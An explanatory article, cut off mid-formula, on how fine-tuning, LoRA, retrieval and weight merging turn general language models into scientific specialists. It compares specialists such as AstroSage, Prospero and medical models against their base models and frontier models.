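# Fine-tuning and retrieval for specialist scientific assistants, and how much domain data they need

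## What do fine-tuning and retrieval change in a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose language model produces text after training on a broad mix of web pages, books, code and papers. Scientists use such models mostly for reading and writing. These tasks made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT. The models are less reliable on questions from a narrow field, because the relevant paper may be missing from the training text or appear there only once among billions of pages.

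Developers commonly adapt a general-purpose model to a scientific field through fine-tuning, retrieval, or both. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, continues the model's training on material from the field and so changes the model itself. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. Each time someone asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input.

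### Assistants and predictors

"AI for science" also covers very different systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence but does not discuss papers or answer questions in words. Its public database holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) points out that people choose the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success for this kind of predictor.

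Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) call these predictors "specialized models" in *AI in Science*, a Google study from September. A "specialist model", by contrast, is a language model with further training for one field. The study combined 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's own assistant, with an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized models and a survey of scientists. It found little overlap in tasks. Scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and predictors for domain-specific predictions, data generation and classification. The study therefore calls the two complements. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed reported using some form of AI every day. This figure may be too high, because the 637 respondents came from online panels, where Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that frequent AI users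 may be over-represented. The division of tasks depends less on who answered the survey, since it also appears in the Gemini logs and the inventory.

The two kinds increasingly work together. Science Skills, a bundle in Google's *Gemini for Science*, connects a language-model agent to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including the AlphaFold Database.

### How weights store facts, and why rare facts suffer

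A language model processes text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. During training, an algorithm feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The algorithm then slightly changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters) to make the actual next token more probable. Training thus lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual next token.

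Training stores a fact such as Dante's birthplace as many small adjustments to the model's weights, not as a separate record. Together, these adjustments make "Florence" likely after "Dante was born in". Researchers have traced many such associations to the model's feed-forward layers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarises their role as roughly that of key-value memories. A pattern in the input serves as the key, and the layer responds by making certain words more likely.

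A model can store only a limited amount of information in its parameters. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 3 gigabytes, including its grammar and reasoning. Better training can fit more skills into fewer parameters, but not more arbitrary facts. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that, at a given size, newer ones were no better at answering obscure factual questions. Across the models used for calibration, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a score about 16 percentage points higher on these questions.

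How often a fact appears in the training data matters as well as size. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 such documents existed and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The rare questions don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who had the background text to read did best on them. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run, which suggests that frequency is a cause of the higher accuracy.

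Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for storing facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it given the passage before it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in encoding, but often by more than 25 in recall. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) lists several other lines of work in which models hold more knowledge than they produce.

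Wikipedia is a favourable case, though, because developers are likely to prioritise it in training. Li's questions cover more obscure facts. Some ask for the subfield and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters cannot answer those reliably. On the most obscure of Li's seven tiers, the best models scored 22–28%, partly by lucky guessing. A result that appears in two papers on laser fusion is probably closer in obscurity to the little-cited researcher than to a Wikipedia article. For specialist questions, then, the fact may be missing from the model, or it may be present but hard to elicit.

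### The methods defined

Continued pretraining extends the original training with the same next-token objective, but on raw text from the field, such as papers and technical reports. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with the answers a developer wants, which trains the model in how to respond to prompts.

Either kind of training can adjust every weight, which takes a great deal of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r set to a small number such as 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this means about 131,000 adjustable parameters instead of 16.8 million. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) puts a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model at about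 40 million parameters, enough to store roughly 10 megabytes of incompressible data. That should be plenty for a format or a manner of answering, but it is very little for a scientific literature.

Retrieval augmentation, often shortened to RAG, doesn't change the model's weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining a frozen model with a library that its owners can update, so that the model writes its answer from both the question and the retrieved passages. Answering from the weights alone is called closed-book, and answering with documents supplied is called open-book.

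Both approaches are older than chat assistants. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in masked words instead of writing text, and within a year researchers had trained versions of it on scientific text. BioBERT used biomedical papers. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019), in *SciBERT*, used 1.14 million papers, and after fine-tuning on labelled examples their model beat ordinary BERT by about 2 points on average at tasks such as finding disease names in a text. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested continued pretraining on four domains and eight tasks, starting from RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. It helped most in fields whose vocabulary was very different from that of RoBERTa's original training text, while training on text from an unrelated field usually made results worse. The largest gain, from 63.0 to 75.4, was in classifying why computing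 papers cite one another, although that test had only 139 items. In the same year, Patrick Lewis and colleagues gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. Large chat models now do most of the visible work, but *Encoder Fine-tuning with Stochastic Sampling Outperforms Open-weight GPT in Astronomy Knowledge Extraction* (2025) still builds on SciBERT. Current assistants also carry out longer jobs. In December, Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, presented tools with which Google's agent platform assembles datasets from the literature and checks citations.

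### One question, three systems

Inertial confinement fusion compresses a capsule of hydrogen fuel, typically with lasers, until the fuel ignites. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, wrote 250 questions about the field and tested a range of models on them. One question asks for the most important three-wave parametric instabilities in a non-magnetized plasma. In these instabilities, one wave, here the laser light, splits into two others, diverting some of its energy. The expected answer is stimulated Raman scattering, stimulated Brillouin scattering and two-plasmon decay.

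The unmodified model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B, an open-weight model from NVIDIA. Its closed-book answer listed four-wave mixing instead of the third process, two-plasmon decay, but also noted that four-wave mixing is not intrinsically a three-wave process. The weights clearly held some information about the topic, but the answer doesn't show whether they lacked the name "two-plasmon decay" or the model failed to produce it.

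Radha and colleagues trained a specialist called Prospero from this starting model, first on about 17 billion tokens of scientific documents and then on about a million worked questions. Prospero named all three instabilities and described the waves each one produces. It did this without being given a document, because the training had changed its weights.

However, the model uses the same weights for every other question, so fine-tuning can affect those answers too. The team drew this example at random from the cases where Prospero corrected its starting model, but Prospero did worse on 21% of the 250 questions. One of those asks how often gas particles strike a wall, per unit area, if there are N of them per unit volume and all move at speed v in random directions. Nemotron gave the textbook result, Nv/4, in two of three attempts. Prospero gave it once, after wavering, and answered Nv/π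 and Nv/2 in the other two attempts. Training also doesn't give the model a way to cite its source. Radha and colleagues note that it is difficult to trace a claim back to a paper once the paper has gone into the weights.

To answer the question about the three instabilities, a retrieval system would instead search a library of plasma-physics papers, perhaps find a review of laser-driven fusion, and paste the relevant paragraphs into the prompt. Nemotron's weights would stay the same, but the prompt would now contain the term "two-plasmon decay", and the reader could check the passage. Without the library, Nemotron would probably make the same mistake as before.

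Retrieval also leaves the model's reasoning unchanged. Radha and colleagues saw this on a harder problem about the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, in which ripples grow at the boundary where a light fluid supports a heavy one. The simple growth formula holds only while the ripples are small, and the problem was to find their size after the formula stops applying. With retrieved documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discussed that limit better than the models without retrieval had, but it still did not reach the right value. A reworded prompt that spelled out the change from one kind of growth to the other produced the correct result.

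### Four things a model may lack

The two methods compete most directly in supplying facts. Continued pretraining can supply a fact if the field's text repeats it often enough, while retrieval needs only one document that contains it, provided the search finds it. When Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from a keyword search of Wikipedia to the prompt, their test models became more accurate at every level of rarity, especially on rare facts. A model that already has the facts gains less from retrieval. On the fusion questions, retrieval clearly helped Gemma 4, a smaller model, but made no statistically significant difference to GPT-5.4.

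A model learns a field's vocabulary and answer formats mainly through training. A token list that Beltagy and colleagues built from scientific papers shared only 42% of its entries with BERT's. But the new list alone added just 0.6 points, and they credit most of SciBERT's advantage to training on scientific text, which shows the terms in use. Supervised fine-tuning teaches answer formats. An intermediate version of Prospero scored lower and lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, as continued pretraining went on, mainly because it left more questions unanswered. Fine-tuning on prompts and answers restored the score.

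Models learn to do a task from worked examples, so supervised fine-tuning is again the natural way to improve their skill at it. On a test of extracting relations between chemicals and proteins, SciBERT scored 75.0 when Beltagy and colleagues froze its weights and trained only a small add-on network, and 83.6 when they fine-tuned the whole model. Some skills improve much less with fine-tuning. Prospero gained 18 points over its starting model on qualitative fusion questions but only 4 on numerical ones, even though most of its worked examples came from mathematics and general science.

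Retrieval is better suited than fine-tuning to recent or private information. Tang and colleagues give the examples of a client's files and yesterday's news, which an owner can add to a library without training the model. Fine-tuning would require a new training run for each update, as well as access to the weights, which the makers of closed models often withhold. In an experimental field such as fusion, an update may also have to correct older material, because new experiments can contradict what earlier ones seemed to show.

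A laboratory can also train a model on private data, and Radha and colleagues expect training to matter for proprietary fields. However, the model may then leak that data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* reports that supervised fine-tuning stored most of the content of secrets planted in the training data. A laboratory that trains on confidential records therefore has to consider who will be allowed to query the model. With retrieval, it can restrict access to individual documents or delete them from the library.

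## How is a general model trained into a specialist?

AstroSage is an astronomy assistant that anyone can download. AstroMLab, a group of astronomers and computer scientists from universities and national laboratories, built it in two sizes from Meta's Llama 3.1. *Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2024) describes the version with 8 billion parameters (8B). *AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes the version with 70 billion (70B), which can also write out its reasoning before it answers. The team built both in much the same way. It collected and cleaned astronomical text, continued Llama's pretraining on that text, fine-tuned the resulting model on questions and answers, and finally averaged its weights with those of a general-purpose model.

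### Collecting and cleaning the text

Astronomers post most of their papers on arXiv, a free online archive. The team collected about 250,000 arXiv papers on astrophysics and general relativity from 2007 to 2024, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles, and about 800 textbooks. It found the Wikipedia articles by following links from the site's astronomy categories, and used a list of keywords such as "deity" and "sports" to remove pages on other subjects.

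Most of the papers were PDF files, so the team used character-recognition software to turn them into plain text. The software sometimes garbles a page, so the team used a language model to calculate each paragraph's perplexity, exp(−average ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each actual token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Garbled paragraphs can score in the billions. The team deleted the 2% of paragraphs with the highest perplexity, which probably removed some sound material too, since tables of numbers also score high.

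The cleaned corpus for the 8B model came to 3.3 billion tokens, or about 20 gigabytes. The team left out the review articles that its test questions came from.

### Continued pretraining

This stage is meant to put the field's knowledge into the weights. Over a corpus of T tokens, the next-token loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for all the weights. Each batch of text moves them one step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

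A good learning rate was hard to find. Frontier, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputer the team used, stops jobs of this size after 12 hours. At a low learning rate, the 8B model did not learn enough in that time, and at a high one, training became unstable. The final run used the highest rate that still worked and made two passes over the corpus in 10 hours, or about 15,000 GPU-hours.

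Training the 70B model for 2.5 passes through its text took about 168,000 GPU-hours. Its loss was still falling when the computing budget ran out, and De Haan and colleagues concluded that further passes would have helped. Memorising the text can also lower the loss, but it should cause an abrupt drop at the start of each new pass, when the same papers repeat, and they saw no such drops.

### Why models forget, and what limits it

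Continued pretraining on astronomy papers rewards a model only for predicting astronomy papers, so the loss doesn't register any damage to its answers about law or cookery. After one small training step on the field's text, the loss on general text changes by approximately

−η ∇L_general · ∇L_field

Training on astronomy text also improves the model on general text if the gradients for the two point in similar directions. If the gradients point in opposing directions, each step that improves the model's astronomy makes its general ability slightly worse, and over thousands of steps it forgets some of what it learned from general text.

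Replay adds general text back into the training data, so that training minimises (1 − λ)L_field + λL_general, where λ is the share of general text. An update that badly damages general ability then no longer lowers the total loss. For the 70B model, the team mixed in random samples from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and drew new samples for each pass. A later section discusses how much general text to use.

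An experiment with older, much smaller models shows how much the order of the training text matters. In *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 on 159 fields one after another, from sports to number theory. The smallest version averaged a perplexity of 27.9 on these fields before training and 19.5 on each field just after training on it. When similar fields followed one another, the average was back at 27.5 by the end of the sequence, so the model had lost almost all its gains. When the fields came in random order, the average ended at 22.5. The grouped order put a long run of scientific papers after the Wikipedia topics, while the random order mixed the two kinds of text throughout, much as replay would. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept more of its gains when similar fields were grouped,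 starting at 17.4 and ending at 15.3.

Adapters such as LoRA limit forgetting in another way, by making only a small correction to the model, but this also limits how much it can learn. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods by training Llama 3 8B on multilingual medical text. The scores are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Training on medical text | General knowledge (MMLU) | Medicine in Chinese (CMB) | Medicine in English (MedQA) |
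|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.3 | 35.6 | 58.9 |
| All weights | 59.2 | 61.7 | 59.2 |
| All weights, with replay | 60.0 | 61.7 | 59.1 |
| LoRA | 64.3 | 48.2 | 58.8 |
| ADEPT | 65.2 | 61.8 | 61.2 |

Training all the weights lowered the model's general knowledge score by 6 points, and replay recovered less than 1 of them. LoRA lowered the score by only 1 point, but its gain in Chinese medicine was about half as large. None of the three methods made a noticeable difference on the English medical questions, so the large gain in the middle column is specific to Chinese and would be a poor guide to how much an English-language specialist would improve.

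LoRA doesn't always protect a model, either. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, on the same text, LoRA reduced its general score from 62.6 to 57.3, a larger loss than training all the weights caused. It also lowered the Chinese medical score by 6 points.

ADEPT, the team's own method, adds new layers to the model and trains only those. It first switches off each existing layer in turn and measures how much the loss on general text rises. The layers that matter most are mainly the early ones. ADEPT then duplicates the layers that matter least, sets the output of each copy to zero so that the model behaves exactly as before, and trains the copies on the field's text. It uses a lower learning rate for the parts of each copy that matter more for general text. In these tests, ADEPT matched or beat full training on medicine with almost no forgetting, though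 so far the evidence comes from its inventors.

### Supervised fine-tuning

After continued pretraining, a model can continue an astronomy paper but is not yet good at answering questions. Several models in the earlier AstroLLaMA series answered astronomy questions worse than the Llama models they started from, and de Haan and colleagues blame this partly on too little fine-tuning.

For the 8B model, they therefore had a language model write more than 11 million question-answer pairs from the papers in the corpus. A language model also graded every pair on whether the answer was correct, whether the question made sense without the paper, whether an astronomer might want to ask it, and overall quality. After checking only a small number of the grades by hand, the team kept the 8.8 million pairs with perfect grades. In one pair, the question is which three phases of galaxy formation appear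 in EAGLE, a computer simulation of the universe, and the answer sorts galaxies by the mass of their stars. The team added general instructions, conversations and summaries of the papers, for a total of about 2 billion tokens. They trained the model on the full set six times, which took almost 14,000 GPU-hours.

Fine-tuning uses the next-token loss again. For the 70B model, the program counted the loss only on the tokens of the answer:

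L = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the answer's token number t. The model therefore learns to produce answers, and gets no practice in writing questions. In the first release of the 70B model, in May 2025, about 31% of the fine-tuning data consisted of questions and answers on astronomy. Another 42% consisted of worked reasoning in mathematics, code, science and general conversation, from which the model learned to write out intermediate steps on request.

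Fine-tuning did not teach every kind of fact. The team also trained the 8B model on each paper's title, date, first author and archive number, hoping that users could then refer to papers by number. Even after six passes, the model could not reliably name the first author. Such facts follow no pattern, and each concerns a single paper. AstroMLab's *AstroSage-70B-20251009* (2025), the information page for the current 70B weights, describes a similar limit. The 70B model does best on topics that about five or more papers discuss. That threshold is the developers' impression rather than a measurement, but it fits what Kandpal and colleagues found about rare facts.

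According to the same page, many of the synthetic answers mention "the article" or "the text", meaning the paper from which the language model generated them. The 70B model learned to do this too, and occasionally refers to a document that the user never supplied.

The revised version of *AstroMLab 4* reports that fine-tuning the 70B model took about 43,000 GPU-hours, although the information page gives 67,000. By either figure, most of the computing went into continued pretraining.

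### Merging the specialist with a general model

Meta publishes Llama 3.1 both as a base model, which has only gone through pretraining, and as an "Instruct" model, which Meta has also trained to follow instructions. AstroSage started from the base model. AstroMLab could not match Meta's instruction training, so it borrowed some of the result by averaging the weights:

θ_merged = α θ_specialist + (1 − α) θ_instruct

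If a certain weight is 0.20 in the specialist and 0.12 in the Instruct model, then with α = 0.75 it becomes 0.18. This works only for models that share an origin, because only then does a weight in one model play roughly the same role as the weight in the same position in the other. Measured from the shared base model θ₀, the merged model has three quarters of the specialist's changes and one quarter of Meta's:

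θ_merged − θ₀ = 0.75(θ_specialist − θ₀) + 0.25(θ_instruct − θ₀)

AstroSage's developers used a refinement of this average called DARE-TIES. It can randomly discard some of each model's changes and scale up the rest, and it resolves conflicts where models have moved a weight in opposite directions. The 8B mixture was 75% specialist and 25% Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the 70B model, the revised paper reports 85% specialist and 15% general-purpose relative, while the information page gives 70% and 30%. There is no theory for choosing these proportions. For the first 70B release, the team found its mixture by trial and error on a private set of astronomy questions.

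Before merging, the 8B specialist scored below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on five of six general tests, which covered areas such as mathematics and graduate-level science. Merging closed much of the gap without reducing the gain in astronomy, although the merged model still followed detailed instructions less well than Meta's model. Forgetting explains only part of the specialist's lower scores before merging. It had never received Meta's instruction training, so the merge mostly added abilities it had never had.

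The merge also raised the 8B model's score on astronomy questions. To find out why, de Haan and colleagues fine-tuned the unmerged specialist on multiple-choice questions about unrelated subjects, in the same answer format. It then scored almost exactly as well as the merged model. The merge had therefore improved how the model answered and had probably added no astronomy knowledge.

### How much AstroSage gained

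The test questions come from *AstroMLab 1*, for which Ting, Nguyen and colleagues drew 4,425 multiple-choice questions from the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics*, a journal of review articles. The revised results for AstroSage use a set of 3,846.

| Size | Llama 3.1 | AstroSage | Share of wrong answers | Cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 75.7% | 81.9% | 24.3% → 18.1% | 26% |
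| 70B | 82.5% | 89.0% | 17.5% → 11.0% | 37% |

The gain is a little over 6 points at both sizes. The 70B model answers about 250 more questions correctly than its starting model, which removes more than a third of the errors. With this many questions, chance accounts for only about 1 point either way, so the improvement is real. However, it can be credited only to the recipe as a whole. The 8.8 million questions and answers also contain facts from the papers, and the scores can't be used to separate what the model learned from those questions and answers from what it learned from the papers themselves.

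Withholding the review articles stopped AstroSage from memorising the passages behind the questions. But the corpus still contained the facts, because reviews summarise earlier papers and many of those were included. The test is therefore a fair measure of whether a model has learned a literature, but it can't show how well the model would handle a result absent from its training data.

The team also ran a small blind test in which three people compared the 8B model's answers to 15 cosmology questions with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They preferred AstroSage in 73% of comparisons, or about 33 of 45. De Haan and colleagues call this statistically significant, which is right if the 45 judgements are independent. But people who compare the same two answers tend to agree. If all three had agreed every time, the result would amount to a preference for AstroSage on 11 of 15 questions, and chance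 alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The test is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the multiple-choice scores.

### Recall, reasoning and newer models

The multiple-choice questions mostly measure recall. Most models, including AstroSage 70B, scored about the same whether or not they reasoned before answering, and de Haan and colleagues suggest this is because the questions require quick recall. Two astronomers from the team scored about 68%, but they had no references and spent only about 30 seconds on each question, so AstroSage's higher score doesn't show that it's better at astronomy.

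General-purpose models have also caught up. In May 2025 the first AstroSage 70B release scored 86.2% on the full set of questions, beating all 37 models it was compared with, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The October release scored 89.0% on the smaller set, the same as Claude 4.5 Opus and slightly below two other general-purpose models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 (89.4%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (90.3%). These differences are too small to rank the models with confidence. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey from June, still describes AstroSage 70B as better than general-purpose reasoning models at astronomy questions, which is no longer true of the best ones.

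AstroSage is still cheaper. De Haan and colleagues estimate that processing the whole astrophysics archive would cost about $1,000 with AstroSage 70B and $10,000 with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

Results differ on problems that require a derivation. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (2025) argues that astronomy Olympiad exams are closer to research than multiple-choice questions are, and reports that general-purpose models reached the gold-medal level on them. A year later, in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested AstroSage on 204 problems from the US astronomy Olympiad. One problem is to find the radius of an "atom" in which only gravity holds an electron to a neutron. A model has to balance the forces and put in the constants rather than just recall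 the answer. GPT-5 graded each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong.

AstroSage 70B earned 33% of the available credit, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct earned 26%. The specialist may have kept some advantage on problems that need reasoning. But with 204 problems, each score is uncertain by about 6 points, so part of the 7-point lead could be luck. GPT-5.5 earned 71%, and GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, earned 65%.

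AstroSage 8B's result on Olympiad problems depends on the baseline. Lama and colleagues report a gain of 8 points over Llama 3.1 8B, but they used the base version, which has no instruction training and scored less than 2%. AstroSage 8B scored 10%, while Llama 3 8B Instruct, a slightly older model with instruction training, scored 12%. At this size, the astronomy training brought no visible benefit.

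Lama and colleagues, some of whom also built AstroSage, warn against using the gap between AstroSage and GPT-5.5 to judge how well specialisation works. AstroSage got most of its reasoning ability from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and the newer models may have seen the published Olympiad solutions in training. A fairer test would give a stronger open model, such as GPT-OSS 120B, the same astronomy training and compare its performance before and after. The team plans to run such tests.

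## Do trained specialists beat general-purpose models?

The answer depends on the opponent. Comparing a specialist with its own starting model shows what the extra training added. Comparing it with the best general-purpose model of the day shows which of the two a scientist should use. On any one test, simple arithmetic links the two comparisons:

specialist − best general model = (specialist − starting model) − (best general model − starting model)

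A specialist's lead over a frontier general-purpose model equals its gain from training minus the gap between its starting model and the frontier model. The gain is fixed once training ends, but the gap grows whenever a company releases a stronger general-purpose model. On the astronomy questions, AstroSage 70B gained 6.5 points from training, but its starting model was 7.8 points behind Gemini 3.0 Flash, so the specialist still scored 1.3 points lower.

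### Medical models against their starting models

In 2023 and 2024, developers released many medical versions of open-weight models such as Llama 2, and typically reported that training on biomedical papers had improved them. Jeong, Garg and colleagues tested seven of these language models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024). They compared each one with the model it was built from, so that the two differed only in medical training. The test used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, including medical licensing exams and questions about research abstracts.

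Small changes in a prompt's layout can affect how well a language model performs, and the best layout may differ even between closely related models. For tests with worked examples in the prompt, the team therefore tried up to 110 combinations of layout and examples for each model and kept that model's best. To allow for chance, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a result as a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of these differences lay entirely on one side of zero, and as a tie otherwise.

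With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Of the seven, only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost whether or not the prompt included worked examples, and its absolute scores were fairly low.

A looser method would have led to the opposite conclusion. Without worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of the comparisons. That figure rose to 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit the medical model, gave the same prompt to its starting model, and counted any lead, however small, as a win.

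In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) added tests based on clinical notes, such as working out what an abbreviation stands for, because exam questions are a poor measure of hospital work. They also increased the number of medical language models to ten. Many notes were too long to fit worked examples alongside them, so the results with three examples cover only three sets of questions. Across the ten models, that gives 30 comparisons, of which the medical models won 8, tied 5 and lost 17.

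The table shows the medical models' results as percentages of all comparisons. In the "letter only" rows, software restricted the models' output to one of the answer letters.

| Test | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.1 | 49.8 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge, three examples, letter only | 11.2 | 74.1 | 14.7 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
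| Clinical notes, three examples, letter only | 33.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning on the task | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning on the task | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

More than half of the losses on the knowledge questions disappeared when the models could answer only with a letter. Many of the medical models had apparently kept their medical knowledge but become worse at giving a usable answer. AstroSage's developers fixed a similar problem by merging models and fine-tuning further.

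Another common argument for medical training is that it gives developers a better model to fine-tune later. To test this, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models of each pair on practice questions from the same set as the test (last two rows). On medical knowledge, the specialists then never lost, so they had learned something from the biomedical papers, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, nearly all the comparisons were ties.

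The gains were probably small partly because the starting models had already been trained on much of the same material. Most of the medical models were trained on articles in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, which common collections of general training text often include too. Fine-tuning also seems to help older starting models more. After fine-tuning, two specialists built on Llama 3 won 50% and 25% of their comparisons on medical knowledge, while three of the four built on the older Llama 2 won 75% each. The fourth won none, so the pattern is only suggestive.

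All of these models are now old, and the tests covered only questions with fixed answers, but the lesson about method still applies. Jeong and colleagues report that the developers of three of the nine medical model families they studied had not compared their models with the models they were built from, and that none of the nine teams had tested whether an improvement could be due to chance.

### Larger gains where the starting model is weak

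A benefit from specialist training is easier to show in German medicine than in English-language medicine, which general-purpose models already handle well. In April 2026, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*) trained three open-weight models on German medical text. They wanted models small enough for hospitals to run on their own computers, because strict data-protection rules can prevent hospitals from sending records to an outside company.

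The team had a language model label about 260,000 German web pages as medical or not. The team then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the German part of FineWeb2, a public web collection. This left 7.3 million documents with 5.1 billion words. The team continued pretraining each model on this text for two passes, then merged the resulting specialist with its starting model to restore its ability to follow instructions.

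Qwen2.5-7B's average score across four German medical tests rose from 59.1% to 65.3%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 49.7% to 56.5%. The strongest starting model, Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, gained the least, from 71.9% to 74.9%. Each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the two smaller models' gains are fairly reliable, but the largest model's gain may be partly due to chance.

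The specialist version of Qwen clearly beat its starting model and closed about half of the gap to the unadapted Mistral Small, from 12.9 points to 6.7. A hospital with enough computing power to run Mistral Small, the larger general-purpose model, would therefore have gotten better results on these tests by using it instead. Mistral Small also scored well below frontier models.

Doll and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini judge pairs of answers to open-ended medical questions. The Qwen specialist won 66% of comparisons with its starting model. It won 31% against the unadapted Mistral Small, up from 9% for Qwen before the training. These figures probably overstate how good the smaller specialists are, because their answers had become longer, which language-model judges tend to prefer. The specialist version of Mistral Small scored higher than its starting model on the multiple-choice tests but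 lost to it in the judged comparisons. This may be partly due to the merging method, which the team had not tuned for the larger model.

The side effects also differed between models. Mistral-7B mixed languages in 12 of 216 answers before training and in 207 afterwards, while Qwen did not have this problem.

The striking headline result for BrainGPT, an earlier specialist model for neuroscience, can obscure how little its training helped. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal and had experts write a second version of each with altered findings. Language models and neuroscientists then tried to pick the real abstract from each pair. The models, which chose the version with the lower perplexity, averaged 81%, against 63% for the neuroscientists.

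Most of that lead came from general-purpose models. The team then made BrainGPT by training Mistral-7B with a LoRA adapter on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. This raised its score by 3 percentage points, or about six more correct answers out of 200 abstracts. The neuroscience text therefore helped a little with predicting results, but the general-purpose model had already learned most of what the test measured.

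### A materials model level with GPT-6 Astra

The best recent evidence for specialists comes from materials science. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a new test and a model trained for the field. The test has 330 multiple-choice problems drawn from real studies, some of them unpublished. In each, the model must choose a result or conclusion that the study supports. One problem gives the strengths of several carbon-fibre composites braided in different patterns, and the model must choose the strength of another braid, which the study measured at 328 megapascals. Experts in each field reviewed the problems, and all the models answered closed-book, without tools.

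The strongest general-purpose model in the comparison was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53.7%. The starting model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 36.7%. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token, so it takes relatively little compute to run. Training raised its score by 18.7 points to 55.4%, which is 1.7 points above Astra. That lead is too small to separate the two models, because with 330 problems Astra's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

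#### The recipe

Training began with continued pretraining on 10.9 billion tokens, about 78.5% from materials literature and 20% from general text for replay. The rest was short summaries and extracts that a language model wrote from the papers.

The team wanted to favour the most useful papers, so it sorted the materials text into 99 groups by type of material, scale and source. It then had a stronger model read passages from each group and answer 786 probe questions. The value of a passage d was

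v(d) = average over the questions of [Δ(d) − Δ(d shuffled)]

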